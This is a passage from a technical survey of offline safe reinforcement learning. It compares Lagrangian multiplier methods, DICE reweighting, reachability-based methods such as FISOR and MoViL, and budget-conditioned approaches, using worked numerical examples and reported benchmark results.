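3. **Add the policy to a mixture.** The mixture gives equal weight to every policy so far, so its estimated cost is the average of their estimated costs.
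4. **Check whether to stop.** The algorithm estimates how much the policy player could gain against the average λ, and how much the multiplier player could gain against the mixture. It stops when the total is below a chosen threshold.
5. **Update λ.** The algorithm shifts weight towards constraints that the latest policy breaks, while the weights together stay within a cap B.

The update in step 5 is a no-regret rule, which means that over many rounds the λ values it produces do almost as well on average as the best single λ chosen in hindsight. This is enough for the average play to converge, even though λ and the latest policy may keep oscillating.

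The method returns the whole mixture of stored policies. At the start of each episode, the robot draws one of them at random and follows it to the end. An engineer who wants a single policy can pick the stored one with the best estimates, but the two-route robot then loses the extra reward the mixture earns.

Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes. The dataset had 5,000 trajectories from a behaviour policy that followed the shortest path with random mistakes. Falling into a hole had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.1, about three-quarters of the behaviour policy's cost. The learned mixture always met the limit in tests, and its performance on the main objective approached that of an online agent trained without the constraint.

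The second task was a racing game in which the agent sees 96 × 96 colour images and has 12 possible actions. The dataset contained 94,000 steps from about 1,500 trajectories. The two constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane to 75% of an unconstrained online agent's levels. The mixture broke the braking limit for the first few rounds, then met both limits while driving about as well as the unconstrained agent. Le and colleagues also tried each of the same multipliers as a fixed penalty in a simpler algorithm, but the resulting policies didn't meet the constraints acceptably. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate than three established evaluation methods on this task.

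These tests suited the method, because both tasks had few actions and the data came from policies with plenty of random variation. Xu and colleagues object that the method assumes the behaviour policy explored enough, which is often untrue of real data, especially when actions are continuous and have many dimensions. The method is also slow. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count two full training runs and four evaluations per round, and warn that evaluation errors can accumulate across rounds.

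### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

BCQ and BEAR are offline algorithms for ordinary reward maximisation that handle continuous actions by keeping the policy close to the data. BCQ trains a model to imitate the behaviour policy, then slightly adjusts the actions the model proposes. BEAR penalises the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ, between the new policy's actions and the recorded ones. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost critic and a multiplier. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tests versions in which a PID controller adjusts the multiplier.

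Xu and colleagues write the general recipe as

maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ κ and D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε,

where Q_r and Q_c are the reward critic and the cost critic, and D measures the distance from the behaviour policy π_β. The algorithm draws a batch of records and updates both critics. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c, while the closeness condition holds the policy near the data. Finally, it updates λ from the average predicted cost. Training takes small steps throughout, so this is much cheaper than solving a full problem in every round.

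The average in the cost condition is over all states in the dataset, not over starting states, and this can bias λ even when the critic is perfect. Recall the 50-step trajectory that enters the circle on steps 21, 22 and 23. From the start, the remaining cost is 3, and it stays at 3 up to and including step 21. It is then 2, then 1, then 0 for the last 27 steps. The average over all 50 states is 66/50 = 1.32. With a limit of 2, the algorithm would lower λ, although every trajectory like this one has a cost of 3. (Discounting changes the numbers but doesn't remove the problem.)

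Chemingui and colleagues tested BEAR-Lag with a strict cost limit of 5. In seven of eight simulated tasks, its cost was more than seven times the limit. In the eighth, it incurred no cost but earned almost no reward. A multiplier that is too small in some tasks and too large in others could produce this pattern, but the scores alone are not enough to establish the cause.

### COptiDICE: reweighting the recorded steps

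COptiDICE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, avoids relying on a critic's estimates for unrecorded actions. It learns a weight for each recorded step, equal to how often the new policy would take that action in that state divided by how often it occurs in the data. This weight, called the stationary distribution correction, w(s, a), is a ratio of two occupancy measures (see the previous section). The policy's cost is then the average of w × c over the dataset.

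Suppose the dataset has 100 trips, 80 by the short route and 20 by the long route, with a cost of 4 for each short trip and 0 for each long trip. To estimate the cost of a policy that takes the short route a quarter of the time, each short trip gets the weight 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125 and each long trip gets 0.75/0.2 = 3.75. The estimate is (80 × 0.3125 × 4)/100 = 1, which equals the policy's true average cost.

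The algorithm finds the weights by learning a value ν(s) for each state. For each recorded step it computes

e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s),

which is positive if the step turned out better than expected after the cost penalty. Steps with a higher e get a higher weight. The exact formula depends on how the designer measures distance from the data. With one simple choice it is w = max(0, 1 + e/α), where a larger α keeps the weights closer to 1 and the policy closer to the data. Training adjusts ν until the weighted steps fit together, so that the weighted visits to each state match the weighted arrivals there. The algorithm updates λ from the weighted cost, and it obtains the policy by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. In principle, finding ν and λ is a single convex problem, whereas BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag have to balance critics, a policy and a multiplier that all change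 at once.

A finite dataset still gives an imprecise cost estimate, and Lee and colleagues found that this basic version often broke the limit. They therefore constrain an upper estimate of the cost, which they find by reweighting the records to make the estimated cost as high as possible. The reweighted dataset must stay within a set distance of the original, and its weighted visits and arrivals must still match.

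In a simplified version of the two-route example, suppose half the recorded short trips had a cost of 8 and half had a cost of 0. The adversary might reweight these to 60% and 40%, which raises the short route's apparent average cost from 4 to 4.8. The policy then takes the short route on 1/4.8, or about 21%, of trips. Its real average cost is 0.83, and its reward falls from 7 to about 6.8. A larger permitted distance gives a larger safety margin and a lower reward.

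This margin is limited because the adversary can only reweight events that are in the data. If none of the recorded short trips happened to go badly, the upper estimate stays low. The designer also has to choose the permitted distance. An earlier evaluation method, CoinDICE, has a formula that links the distance to a confidence level for very large datasets, but COptiDICE solves a simpler problem and treats the distance as a setting to tune.

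Later researchers changed how these algorithms train ν to make them work better on large continuous tasks. Kim and colleagues show that this change makes the cost estimate wrong, because the new weights correct the choice of action within each state but not how often the policy reaches that state. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded robots turned into a corridor where every step has a cost, and the new policy never turns in. The estimate still includes the corridor's cost because its states keep their recorded frequency. In other situations the same error could make a policy look safer than it is. When Kim and colleagues updated λ from these weights, the resulting policies completely failed to keep within the limit.

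Their algorithm, CORSDICE, solves a second convex problem to recover how often the policy visits each state, then multiplies the two corrections. This requires training another network. On three simulated locomotion tasks, it reduced the typical error in estimated return from 91 to 21, from 88 to 26 and from 112 to 9. These were errors in reward rather than cost, but the same weights are used to estimate both. With the corrected estimate, CORSDICE kept its mean cost within the limit on all 38 tasks in the main test.

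### Staying close to unsafe data

Xu and colleagues argue that the two conditions in the general recipe, staying close to the recorded behaviour and keeping within the cost limit, can conflict. If some of the recorded behaviour is unsafe, a policy that stays close to it will copy some unsafe actions and may exceed the limit. Deleting the unsafe trajectories removes the conflict, but also removes high-reward steps that a good policy could combine with safe ones.

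The two-route example shows how the cost limit and the distance limit can conflict. Suppose the recorded robots took the short route on 80% of trips, for an average cost of 3.2. We can measure a new policy's distance from the data by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_β) over the new policy's choices. The best policy within the cost limit takes the short route on 25% of trips, at a distance of 0.70. If the permitted distance ε is 0.3, the safest policy allowed still takes the short route on about 45% of trips, for a cost of 1.8. No policy satisfies both limits, so λ grows without bound.

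If the recorded robots took the short route on 40% of trips instead, their cost of 1.6 would still break the limit, but the best policy would be at a distance of 0.05, within the allowed 0.3. So unsafe data do not by themselves cause a conflict. Whether one arises also depends on how the algorithm measures closeness and how strictly it enforces it. A rule that only forbids actions absent from the data would let the robot take the long route every time, even if only a fifth of recorded trips did.

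Lee and colleagues compared methods on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. They collected the data with a policy whose cost was either 0.09 (safe) or 0.11 (unsafe). With data from the safe policy, methods that stayed near the data kept to the limit better than a method that relied on a model fitted to the data. With data from the unsafe policy, COptiDICE with its upper cost estimate generally met the limit, while every other method broke it severely.

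This supports the practical side of Xu and colleagues' argument, but the explanation must differ somewhat. COptiDICE penalizes distance from the data rather than strictly limiting it, so its exact solution always meets the cost limit if any policy can. The basic version must therefore have failed because of estimation error. Staying near a safe policy plausibly leaves a margin that absorbs such errors, while staying near an unsafe one does not. The upper estimate restores the margin, so an algorithm can stay close to unsafe data if it is cautious enough about cost.

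On a simulated walking robot, Lee and colleagues also lowered the share of safe trajectories from 80% to 50% and then 20%. Reward and cost rose together for every method, though COptiDICE with the upper estimate was affected least. Removing unsafe trajectories does not guarantee a safe policy either. In Chemingui and colleagues' tests, a policy trained only to imitate safe trajectories still had a mean cost above the limit in seven of eight tasks.

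### O3SRL: choosing among a few multipliers

Chemingui and colleagues designed O3SRL to run the repeated game of Le and colleagues with less computation. In the general version, each round replaces the recorded reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), where the term (1 − γ)κ spreads the limit κ over the steps of a discounted trajectory. Any offline reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train a policy on the altered dataset. A no-regret rule updates λ, and the final result is the average of all the policies.

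The practical version allows only a few values of λ, usually five between 0 and 5. It chooses among them with EXP3, an algorithm for making repeated choices when only the chosen option's outcome is observed. EXP3 keeps a probability for each value and draws one λ each round. The policy then takes ten small training steps with that penalty. Because λ is chosen to minimise the penalised reward, EXP3 then lowers the probability of that λ according to the reward's estimated value.

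A coarse set of values for λ can work because λ enters the Lagrangian linearly. In the two-route example, the right multiplier is 1, and drawing 0 on 80% of rounds and 5 on 20% gives the same average penalty. In the experiments, even two values kept costs near zero. Using five values gave slightly more reward, and using ten added little.

The method avoids off-policy evaluation, as Chemingui and colleagues say, only in the sense that it needs no separate evaluation procedure. EXP3 still needs an estimated value, and their proof assumes that this estimate is right on average. Distribution shift can make that assumption false. To save memory, the practical algorithm returns the last policy instead of the average, so the theorem about the average does not directly apply to it.

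The results depend heavily on the largest permitted λ. With a maximum of 2, five of the eight tasks broke the limit, and the cost on a task with a circling drone was 13 times the limit. A maximum of 5 brought the mean cost within the limit on all eight. A maximum of 10 did too, but lowered the drone's normalised reward from 0.49 to 0.37. Restricting λ to a bounded range changes the solution if the range excludes the multiplier that the problem requires, although Chemingui and colleagues argue that the restriction makes no difference. If the two-route rewards were ten times larger, the required multiplier would be 10, so with a maximum of 2 the robot would always take the short route. Chemingui and colleagues partly address this by clipping and rescaling the rewards in each dataset.

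Chemingui and colleagues also compared O3SRL with fixed multipliers on the drone task. With a cost limit of 5, the best fixed multiplier that stayed safe had a reward of 0.47, against 0.49 for O3SRL. With a limit of 40, the rewards were 0.52 and 0.65. At the strict limit, O3SRL's main advantage is therefore that it avoids a search for the right multiplier. But they compared settings for its maximum λ and number of training steps per round by running policies in the simulator, which someone with only a dataset cannot do.

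With these settings, O3SRL was the only method in their comparison whose mean cost was within the strict limit on all eight tasks. On one task, however, in which a drone flies along a corridor, the normalised cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs cannot be negative, these figures imply that one run produced a policy with about twice the permitted cost and the other two produced policies with almost no cost.

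### What the guarantees assume about the data

Le and colleagues prove that, with enough data and computation, their mixture comes close to the best feasible reward and approximately satisfies every constraint. Their main assumption is good coverage, meaning that no sequence of policies would take the agent to any state and action vastly more often than the pair appears in the dataset. This holds, for example, if the behaviour policy gives every action at least some minimum probability and transitions are random enough to spread the agent over the states.

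They also mention the combination lock, a problem where coverage fails. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. A behaviour policy that chooses at random gets through about once in a million attempts. The amount of data needed to learn about the final room grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, weaken these requirements. Their algorithm, PDCA, reverses the order of play by first improving the policy gradually and then setting the multiplier λ based on the policy's estimated cost. With a single constraint, λ is 0 if the estimate is within the limit and a maximum value B if it is not. The result is again a mixture of all the policies.

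PDCA's coverage condition applies to each candidate policy separately instead of to every possible sequence of policies, and it limits an average of the squared weights w, not the largest weight. For a robot that always takes the long route, this average is 5 if a fifth of the recorded trips took that route, and 1,000 if one in a thousand did. The amount of data the bound requires is proportional to this average, so the rarer route needs 200 times as much. If no recorded trip took the long route, there is no guarantee.

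Hong and colleagues also relax the requirements on what the critic can represent. Le and colleagues assume that applying one step of the critic's recursion to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. A larger network can violate this assumption even when a smaller one satisfies it. PDCA only needs to represent the true reward and cost predictions of the candidate policies, along with the weights w of one optimal policy.

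Under these assumptions, the reward shortfall and the cost violation are both small with high probability, and halving them takes about four times as much data. Aiming for a slightly stricter limit can remove the violation with the same order of data. This requires Slater's condition to hold with a known slack, and the slack also determines how large B must be. If the slack is a tenth of the largest possible total cost, B must exceed 10 for the proof to bound the violation.

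These bounds describe how errors shrink, but they are far too loose for deciding how many trajectories to collect. The data requirement for PDCA contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. Hong and colleagues give the corresponding factor for Constrained Batch Policy Learning as 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰, or 10²⁰ at the same γ.

For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, some theorems need the data to cover only one good policy, because the algorithm can be pessimistic about everything else. Hong and colleagues explain that their multiplier method needs data covering every policy that training passes through, because the algorithm must know whether each policy's cost is above or below the limit to decide whether to raise or lower λ. They leave the weaker coverage condition to future work. Chemingui and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, *Safe and Efficient*,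 on a related method for partial coverage. Their own theorem for O3SRL takes as given the accuracy of the offline learner, which depends on how well the data cover the best policy. That policy changes with λ, so the data have to cover the best policy for each multiplier the algorithm tries.

For robot tasks, Hong and colleagues ran a version of PDCA that replaces the theorem's exact optimisation steps with small updates to neural networks. Averaged over three cost limits, it exceeded the limit on four of five tasks in a public simulated benchmark, with costs 2.3 to 3.5 times the permitted amount.

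## How do methods enforce the limit without a multiplier on cost?

The multiplier method subtracts predicted cost from the policy's objective, so an error in the prediction distorts both the policy and the multiplier λ. Instead of using a multiplier, Constraints Penalized Q-learning and Budget-Conditioned Reachability reject actions whose predicted cost is too high. FISOR rejects actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. LSPC trains a model that mostly proposes low-cost actions, then searches those actions for ones with high reward.

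### CPQ: rejecting actions above the limit

Constraints Penalized Q-learning, or CPQ, is the algorithm of Xu and colleagues. It repeats three updates.

1. **Raise the predicted cost of out-of-distribution actions.** The cost critic minimises E[(Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, a′))²] − α E[Q_c(s, ã)], where a′ is the policy's action in the next state and ã is an out-of-distribution action. The squared term fits the recorded costs, and the other term pushes up the prediction for ã.
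2. **Pass reward back only through allowed actions.** The target for the reward critic is r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s′, a′). The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
3. **Improve the policy.** The policy maximises the average of 1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s, a).

A single test thus excludes both recorded actions whose cost is too high and unfamiliar actions. The method treats a rejected action as having zero future reward. This is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, a value of zero could make a rejected action look attractive.

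CPQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) on the dataset to detect out-of-distribution actions. The encoder maps an action and its state to a distribution over a short code z, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and z. Training also keeps the code distributions of recorded actions close to a standard normal. CPQ then samples several actions from the current policy and treats an action as out-of-distribution if its code distribution is further from the standard normal than a threshold d.

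The weight α can adjust automatically, rising until the predicted cost of these actions reaches 1.5κ. Mathematically, α is also a multiplier, but it controls the critic's predictions rather than the policy's trade-off between cost and reward.

Raising the predicted cost of unrecorded actions also distorts the predictions for nearby recorded ones. Dual gradient descent, the usual multiplier update, worked badly with this critic, probably because the Lagrangian depends on the size of Q_c, though Xu and colleagues do not analyse the cause. Suppose κ = 1 and the distortion raises a safe action's predicted cost from 0.2 to 0.8. At λ = 5, this lowers the action's value in the policy's objective by 3, and the higher average predicted cost also pushes λ up. The action still passes the test Q_c ≤ κ, because 0.8 is below 1.

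CPQ also doesn't need an explicit rule to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so it avoids the conflict between meeting the cost limit and staying close to unsafe data.

CPQ's drawback is that it tests each action separately. In the two-route example, with κ = 1, the short route has a cost of 4 and fails the test. The robot therefore always takes the long route and earns a reward of 6, while the best mixture of the two routes earns 7.

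CPQ also compares the predicted remaining cost with the whole limit in every state, ignoring any cost already incurred. Suppose the limit κ is 5 and every trip starts with an unavoidable cost of 3. The robot then chooses between an action with no cost and a more rewarding one with a cost of 3. CPQ allows the more rewarding action because 3 is below 5, which brings the total to 6. At the start of the trip, the predicted cost of 6 exceeds the limit, but the robot has no other action available. Xu and colleagues' proof that expected cost stays within the limit therefore requires every state to have at least one action whose predicted cost is within the limit.

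Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with motor torque as the cost. Half of the 2 million recorded steps came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. In BEAR-Lag, the multipliers for cost and for closeness to the data rose in turn until their penalties outweighed the reward. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the detector wrongly flagging familiar actions as unfamiliar.

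### FISOR: staying where safety is still possible

CPQ limits average cost. For a hazard that a robot must never enter, a more direct question is whether it can still avoid the hazard from its present state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control engineering, answers this with the violation function h(s), which is positive only in unsafe states. The reachability value is

V_h*(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t), starting from s₀ = s.

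V_h*(s) is the worst future violation starting from state s, under the policy that makes it as small as possible. The feasible region is the set of states where V_h*(s) ≤ 0, from which some policy stays safe forever. From any other state, every policy eventually breaks the constraint.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a stairwell and heading straight for it. The robot cannot turn, and braking slows it by 1.5 metres per second every second. Let h be its distance past the edge, negative before the edge. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1.33 metres to stop, so V_h* = −0.67. At 3 metres per second, it needs 3 metres, so V_h* = 1. The current cost is 0 in both cases, but at 3 metres per second the robot can no longer avoid falling.

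Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, estimate this value from a fixed dataset. Their method, FISOR, trains a critic Q_h(s, a) on the target

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

The maximum propagates the worst violation backwards through time, whereas an ordinary cost critic adds up costs. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the exact reachability value.

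V_h(s′) should be the lowest Q_h among the actions available in s′. A search over all actions would include unrecorded ones whose danger the critic underestimates, so FISOR fits V_h to recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. At the usual setting of 0.9, errors on actions with Q_h below V_h count nine times as much as errors on those above it, so V_h settles near the Q_h of the safest recorded actions. The "largest feasible region" is therefore the largest that the data support. If a sharp swerve would save the robot but no recorded robot swerved, FISOR will probably classify the state as infeasible.

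One could instead train an ordinary cost critic and require a predicted cost of zero. But cost cannot be negative, so a safe state's true cost is exactly at the limit, and even a small positive error makes the state look unsafe. The reachability value can be well below zero, which leaves room for error. When Zheng and colleagues substituted the cost critic, the estimated infeasible region became much too large. On a task with a running car, normalised reward fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

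### Different aims inside and outside the region

FISOR gives the policy a different aim on each side of the boundary. Inside the feasible region it maximises reward using only actions with Q_h ≤ 0, which keep the robot inside. Outside the region a violation is unavoidable, so it ignores reward and makes the violation as small as possible. The resulting policy is a reweighted copy of the behaviour policy, π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · w(s, a), with

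- w = exp(α₁A_r) in a feasible state if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and w = 0 if Q_h(s, a) > 0;
- w = exp(−α₂A_h) in an infeasible state.

The advantage A_r = Q_r − V_r is the amount by which an action's predicted reward exceeds the state's value, and A_h = Q_h − V_h is the same difference for danger. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how far the policy can move from the data.

The hazard critic, the reward critic and the policy are trained separately. Neither critic depends on the policy, so errors in the policy cannot feed back into the critics as they can in BCQ-Lag.

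This separation has its own drawback, because the reward critic ignores safety. Suppose a left-hand corridor leads to a reward of 10 through a hazard or 2 around it, and a right-hand corridor leads to a reward of 5 with no hazard. Both corridors are feasible, since the robot can always go around the hazard. The reward critic values the left at 10, so the policy mostly turns left, then avoids the hazard and receives only 2. CPQ would value the left at 2 and turn right, provided that the hazard's cost exceeds κ, because it doesn't pass reward back through rejected actions.

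The reweighted policy can change abruptly at the edge of the region, and several different actions may be good in one state, so FISOR represents the policy with a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to recorded actions, and a network learns to predict that noise. The squared error for each record is multiplied by w. To choose an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. FISOR generates 16 candidate actions this way and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

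Zheng and colleagues tested their method on six simulated car tasks, with parts of it removed or replaced. The complete method met the cost limit on all six. The policy broke the limit on five tasks without training in infeasible states, and also on five when a single bell curve replaced the diffusion model. Recovery behaviour probably matters so much because robots end up in states that the critic classes as infeasible.

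FISOR aims for zero violations whatever κ is, so it cannot take advantage of a limit that permits some cost. When transitions are random, it can also accept actions that risk a violation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* notes that reachability analysis typically assumes a deterministic policy. FISOR's squared error averages over the recorded next states. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, with γ = 0.99. If an action leads to a violation at the next step with probability p, and otherwise to permanent safety, its Q_h is 25.74p − 1. An action with a 3% chance of a violation then has a value of −0.23 and counts as feasible.

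### FOCAL and MoViL: later uses of reachability

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, which keeps FISOR's hazard critic but changes how the policy learns from it, to address problems with the exponential weights. If a critic overestimates an advantage by three times the temperature (the constant that divides the advantage in the exponent), the record's weight grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and a few such records can dominate training. Implementations usually cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight, even if their estimated advantages differ.

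FOCAL uses a CVAE as its policy. For a recorded action a, let â be the decoder's reconstruction. The main part of the loss is

- ‖a − â‖² − μ_r Q_r(s, â) for feasible records;
- ‖a − â‖² + μ_h Q_h(s, â) for infeasible records.

The squared distance keeps â near the recorded action, while the critic's slope shifts it towards more reward or less danger. The scaling factors μ_r and μ_h keep the size of the critic terms stable. A record is used to train the policy only if V_h and Q_h match on feasibility. The paper proves that the variance of the update grows at most in proportion to the variance of the critic's error, whereas with uncapped exponential weights it grows exponentially. In a test on two tasks, a version with capped exponential weights exceeded the cost limit at several points in training, while FOCAL stayed below it.

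When acting, FOCAL draws codes z from a normal distribution whose width shrinks from 1 to 0.1 as V_h rises towards zero, so the robot's choices become more typical of the data as it nears danger. It decodes the codes into candidate actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those with Q_h ≤ 0. If there are none, it picks the candidate with the lowest Q_h. FISOR always picks the candidate with the lowest Q_h, which gives up reward even when every candidate is safe. FOCAL is also faster, since a CVAE produces an action in one pass. On a simulated walking robot, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps, while FISOR took about 18.

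According to the paper, its filter reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. The safety bound applies to the target action used in training, not the action the robot executes, and even then it allows Q_h to be slightly positive.

Both methods keep the discount factor in the hazard critic. Wang and Zhang (2026) object in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that discounting shrinks the values of distant events, so zero may no longer mark the true boundary. The size of the effect depends on h. If h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, and γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in k steps gives V_h = 26 × 0.99ᵏ − 1. This drops below zero at k = 325, so the critic would class a state 325 steps from a certain violation as feasible. If h were 1 in unsafe states, this would happen at 69 steps.

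MoViL works with sets of states. K₀ contains every state that is safe now. K₁ contains the states in K₀ from which some action is certain to lead back into K₀, K₂ contains the states in K₁ from which some action is certain to lead back into K₁, and so on. The state of the fast robot near the stairwell is in the early sets, but it drops out of Kₖ once k steps are enough for the robot to reach the edge. Under mild conditions, the states that never drop out are exactly those from which the system can stay safe forever.

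A network learns each set from yes-or-no labels, which do not weaken with distance. But a state excluded by mistake stays excluded, which can cause states that lead to it to be excluded too. MoViL therefore keeps any state followed in the data by at least k safe steps. At deployment, a policy that imitates good trajectories proposes an action and a classifier checks it. If the action fails the check, a fallback chooses another. The guarantee for learning from data assumes deterministic transitions, small classifier errors and a behaviour policy that chose safe continuations often enough.

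### LSPC: looking for reward among safe actions

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to average cost. Their framework, LSPC, first trains a CVAE to imitate the cheaper recorded actions. Each record gets the weight

exp(ω(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a))),

so an action counts for more if its predicted future cost is below the value of the state. The constant ω sets how strongly cost matters.

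In the two-route example, suppose the data contain 80 short trips and 20 long ones. Both routes start in the same state, so they have the same V_c, and only their difference in cost affects the relative weights. With ω = 1, a short trip has e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, of the weight of a long one. The model then proposes the short route about 7% of the time, which gives an average cost of 0.27. With ω = 0.5, it proposes the short route 35% of the time, and the average cost is 1.4. This calculation doesn't use the limit κ, so if κ is 1, the designer has to choose an ω large enough to keep the average cost within that limit.

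LSPC-S, the conservative version, draws z only from the most probable part of the standard normal distribution. LSPC-O adds another encoder that chooses z based on the state to maximise reward, while the decoder stays fixed. A squashing function keeps z between −ε and ε, so the encoder can choose only among actions that the safe model produces from typical values of z. A smaller ε makes the policy more cautious.

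This method separates the two aims by using the cost critic to shape the decoder and the reward critic to select among the actions the decoder can produce. It also avoids CPQ's problem of having no action left, because the decoder always produces one. Its weakness is that it depends on which codes produce which actions. If the decoder produces the short route only from codes beyond 1.8 in either direction, which together have a probability of about 7%, then ε = 1 rules it out. But if a code near zero produces the short route, the reward encoder will tend to select that code. Training should make typical codes correspond to safe actions, but it does not guarantee this for every state.

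Koirala and colleagues prove that cost exceeds the limit by at most

2C_m/(1 − γ)² · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)),

where C_m is the largest cost of one step. Here ε₁ is an assumed bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and the safe model, and ε₂ is an assumed bound on the divergence between the safe model and the optimal policy. At γ = 0.99, with both set to 0.01, the bound is about 2,800C_m. The largest discounted cost that any policy can have is 100C_m, so the bound is informative only if the policies are almost identical. The practical case for LSPC therefore depends on its test results.

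### Budget-Conditioned Reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, apply the logic of reachability to a limit on total cost. Their method, BCRL, asks whether the remaining budget is enough to finish. It estimates the minimum achievable future cost,

Q_C*(s, a) = the lowest expected discounted cost of any policy that takes action a in state s,

and V_C*(s), which is the lowest Q_C* in that state. Given a budget δ, the safe action set is

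A(s, δ) = {a : Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ}.

If V_C*(s) ≤ δ, the set contains at least the action with the lowest expected cost. Q_C* depends only on the environment, so BCRL can learn it once, before optimizing for reward. CPQ's cost critic instead evaluates the current policy and changes with it.

The budget becomes part of the state, and the policy is π(a|s, δ). If transitions and the policy are deterministic, the budget after a step with cost c is

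δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

The division by γ is needed because discounting restarts at the next step. The condition c + γ × (future cost) ≤ δ is the same as future cost ≤ (δ − c)/γ. In the earlier example, the limit is 5 and the first step has an unavoidable cost of 3. Without discounting, the robot has 2 left after that step, so it can no longer take the action that costs 3, and the total stays at 3.

This rule fails when transitions are random. Suppose a robot can enter, at zero cost, a building where the lift works half of the time. If the lift works, the robot can finish at zero cost. If not, it must cross an avoid region for 4 steps, at a cost of 4. The minimum expected cost is 2, so with a budget of 2 the robot may enter. Without discounting, the rule then leaves a budget of 2 in both cases. If the lift works, the robot may use up that budget on a rewarding shortcut. If the lift is broken, the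 rule allows no action because the robot needs a budget of 4, but it still has to cross. The average cost is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which exceeds the limit.

For this case Brahmanage and Kumar use

δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ.

The robot's new budget is the minimum the new state requires plus the slack it had before. In the example the slack is 0, so the new budget is 0 if the lift works and 4 if it is broken, for an average of 2. Averaged over the possible next states, the new budget equals (δ − c)/γ, and with deterministic transitions the two rules are identical. If the starting state is random, the starting budget needs a similar adjustment. With these budgets and exact values, every policy that chooses only from A(s, δ) meets the average limit, provided that some policy can.

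BCRL excludes some policies that meet the cost limit. In the lift example, a budget of 3 leaves a slack of 1, so the robot may incur 1 extra unit of cost whether or not the lift works. A policy that takes a shortcut costing 2 when the lift works and incurs no extra cost when it is broken would also average 3, but BCRL forbids it. In a grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the best policy exactly, BCRL matched it when movement was deterministic and earned slightly less reward when movement was random.

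BCRL trains offline in three stages. It first learns Q_C* and V_C* from recorded actions alone, using the same kind of asymmetric loss as FISOR. It then gives each record a random budget of at least Q_C*(s, a) and computes the next budget. This discards no data, because a large enough budget allows even a high-cost action. Finally, an ordinary offline algorithm learns to maximise reward on the extended records. Since the budget is an input, a user can change the limit after training.

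The safe set restricts only the training records. Brahmanage and Kumar found no need for further penalties, since offline algorithms already keep the policy close to the data. But a network that must generalise across states and budgets may still output an action outside the set.

### What happens when the critic is wrong

Each method needs its cost or hazard critic to be right about something different.

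| Method | Kind of safety | What the critic must get right |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Average cost | Whether an action's expected cost is above κ |
| FISOR, FOCAL, MoViL | State-wise, no violations | Whether a safe continuation exists |
| LSPC | Average cost, with κ absent from training | How much more one action costs than another in the same state |
| BCRL | Average cost | The amount of the minimum future cost at every step |

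When κ = 1 and the critic predicts a cost of 2 for the short route, whose true cost is 4, CPQ still rejects the route and the real cost is 0. The multiplier method ends up with a real cost of 2. If the critic predicts 1, CPQ accepts the route on every trip, at a real cost of 4, which is no better than the multiplier method. A threshold therefore works despite moderate errors but fails abruptly when they get larger, whereas LSPC degrades gradually. With ω = 1 and a predicted cost of 1, LSPC's safe model proposes the short route on 60% of trips, at a real cost of 2.4.

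If the critic instead adds 1.5 to every prediction, both routes fail CPQ's test, so CPQ's objective is zero for both and doesn't favor the safe one. The error cancels out in LSPC, which uses only differences between predictions for the same state.

The state-wise methods depend on the data containing examples of the danger. If every recorded robot crossed an icy patch without slipping, the hazard critic can't learn from those records that the patch is unsafe. FISOR also picks the action with the lowest of 16 hazard estimates, which favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. As a precaution, FOCAL uses the higher prediction of two hazard critics, but both learn from the same data and can miss the same danger.

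In BCRL, the choice of budget rule determines whether the robot can react to a mistake. The deterministic rule subtracts the cost the robot actually incurred, so an unexpected cost of 3 reduces its remaining budget. The rule for random transitions uses only learned values. If the critic predicted no cost before or after that step, the budget stays the same apart from the division by γ, and the robot does not react to the cost.

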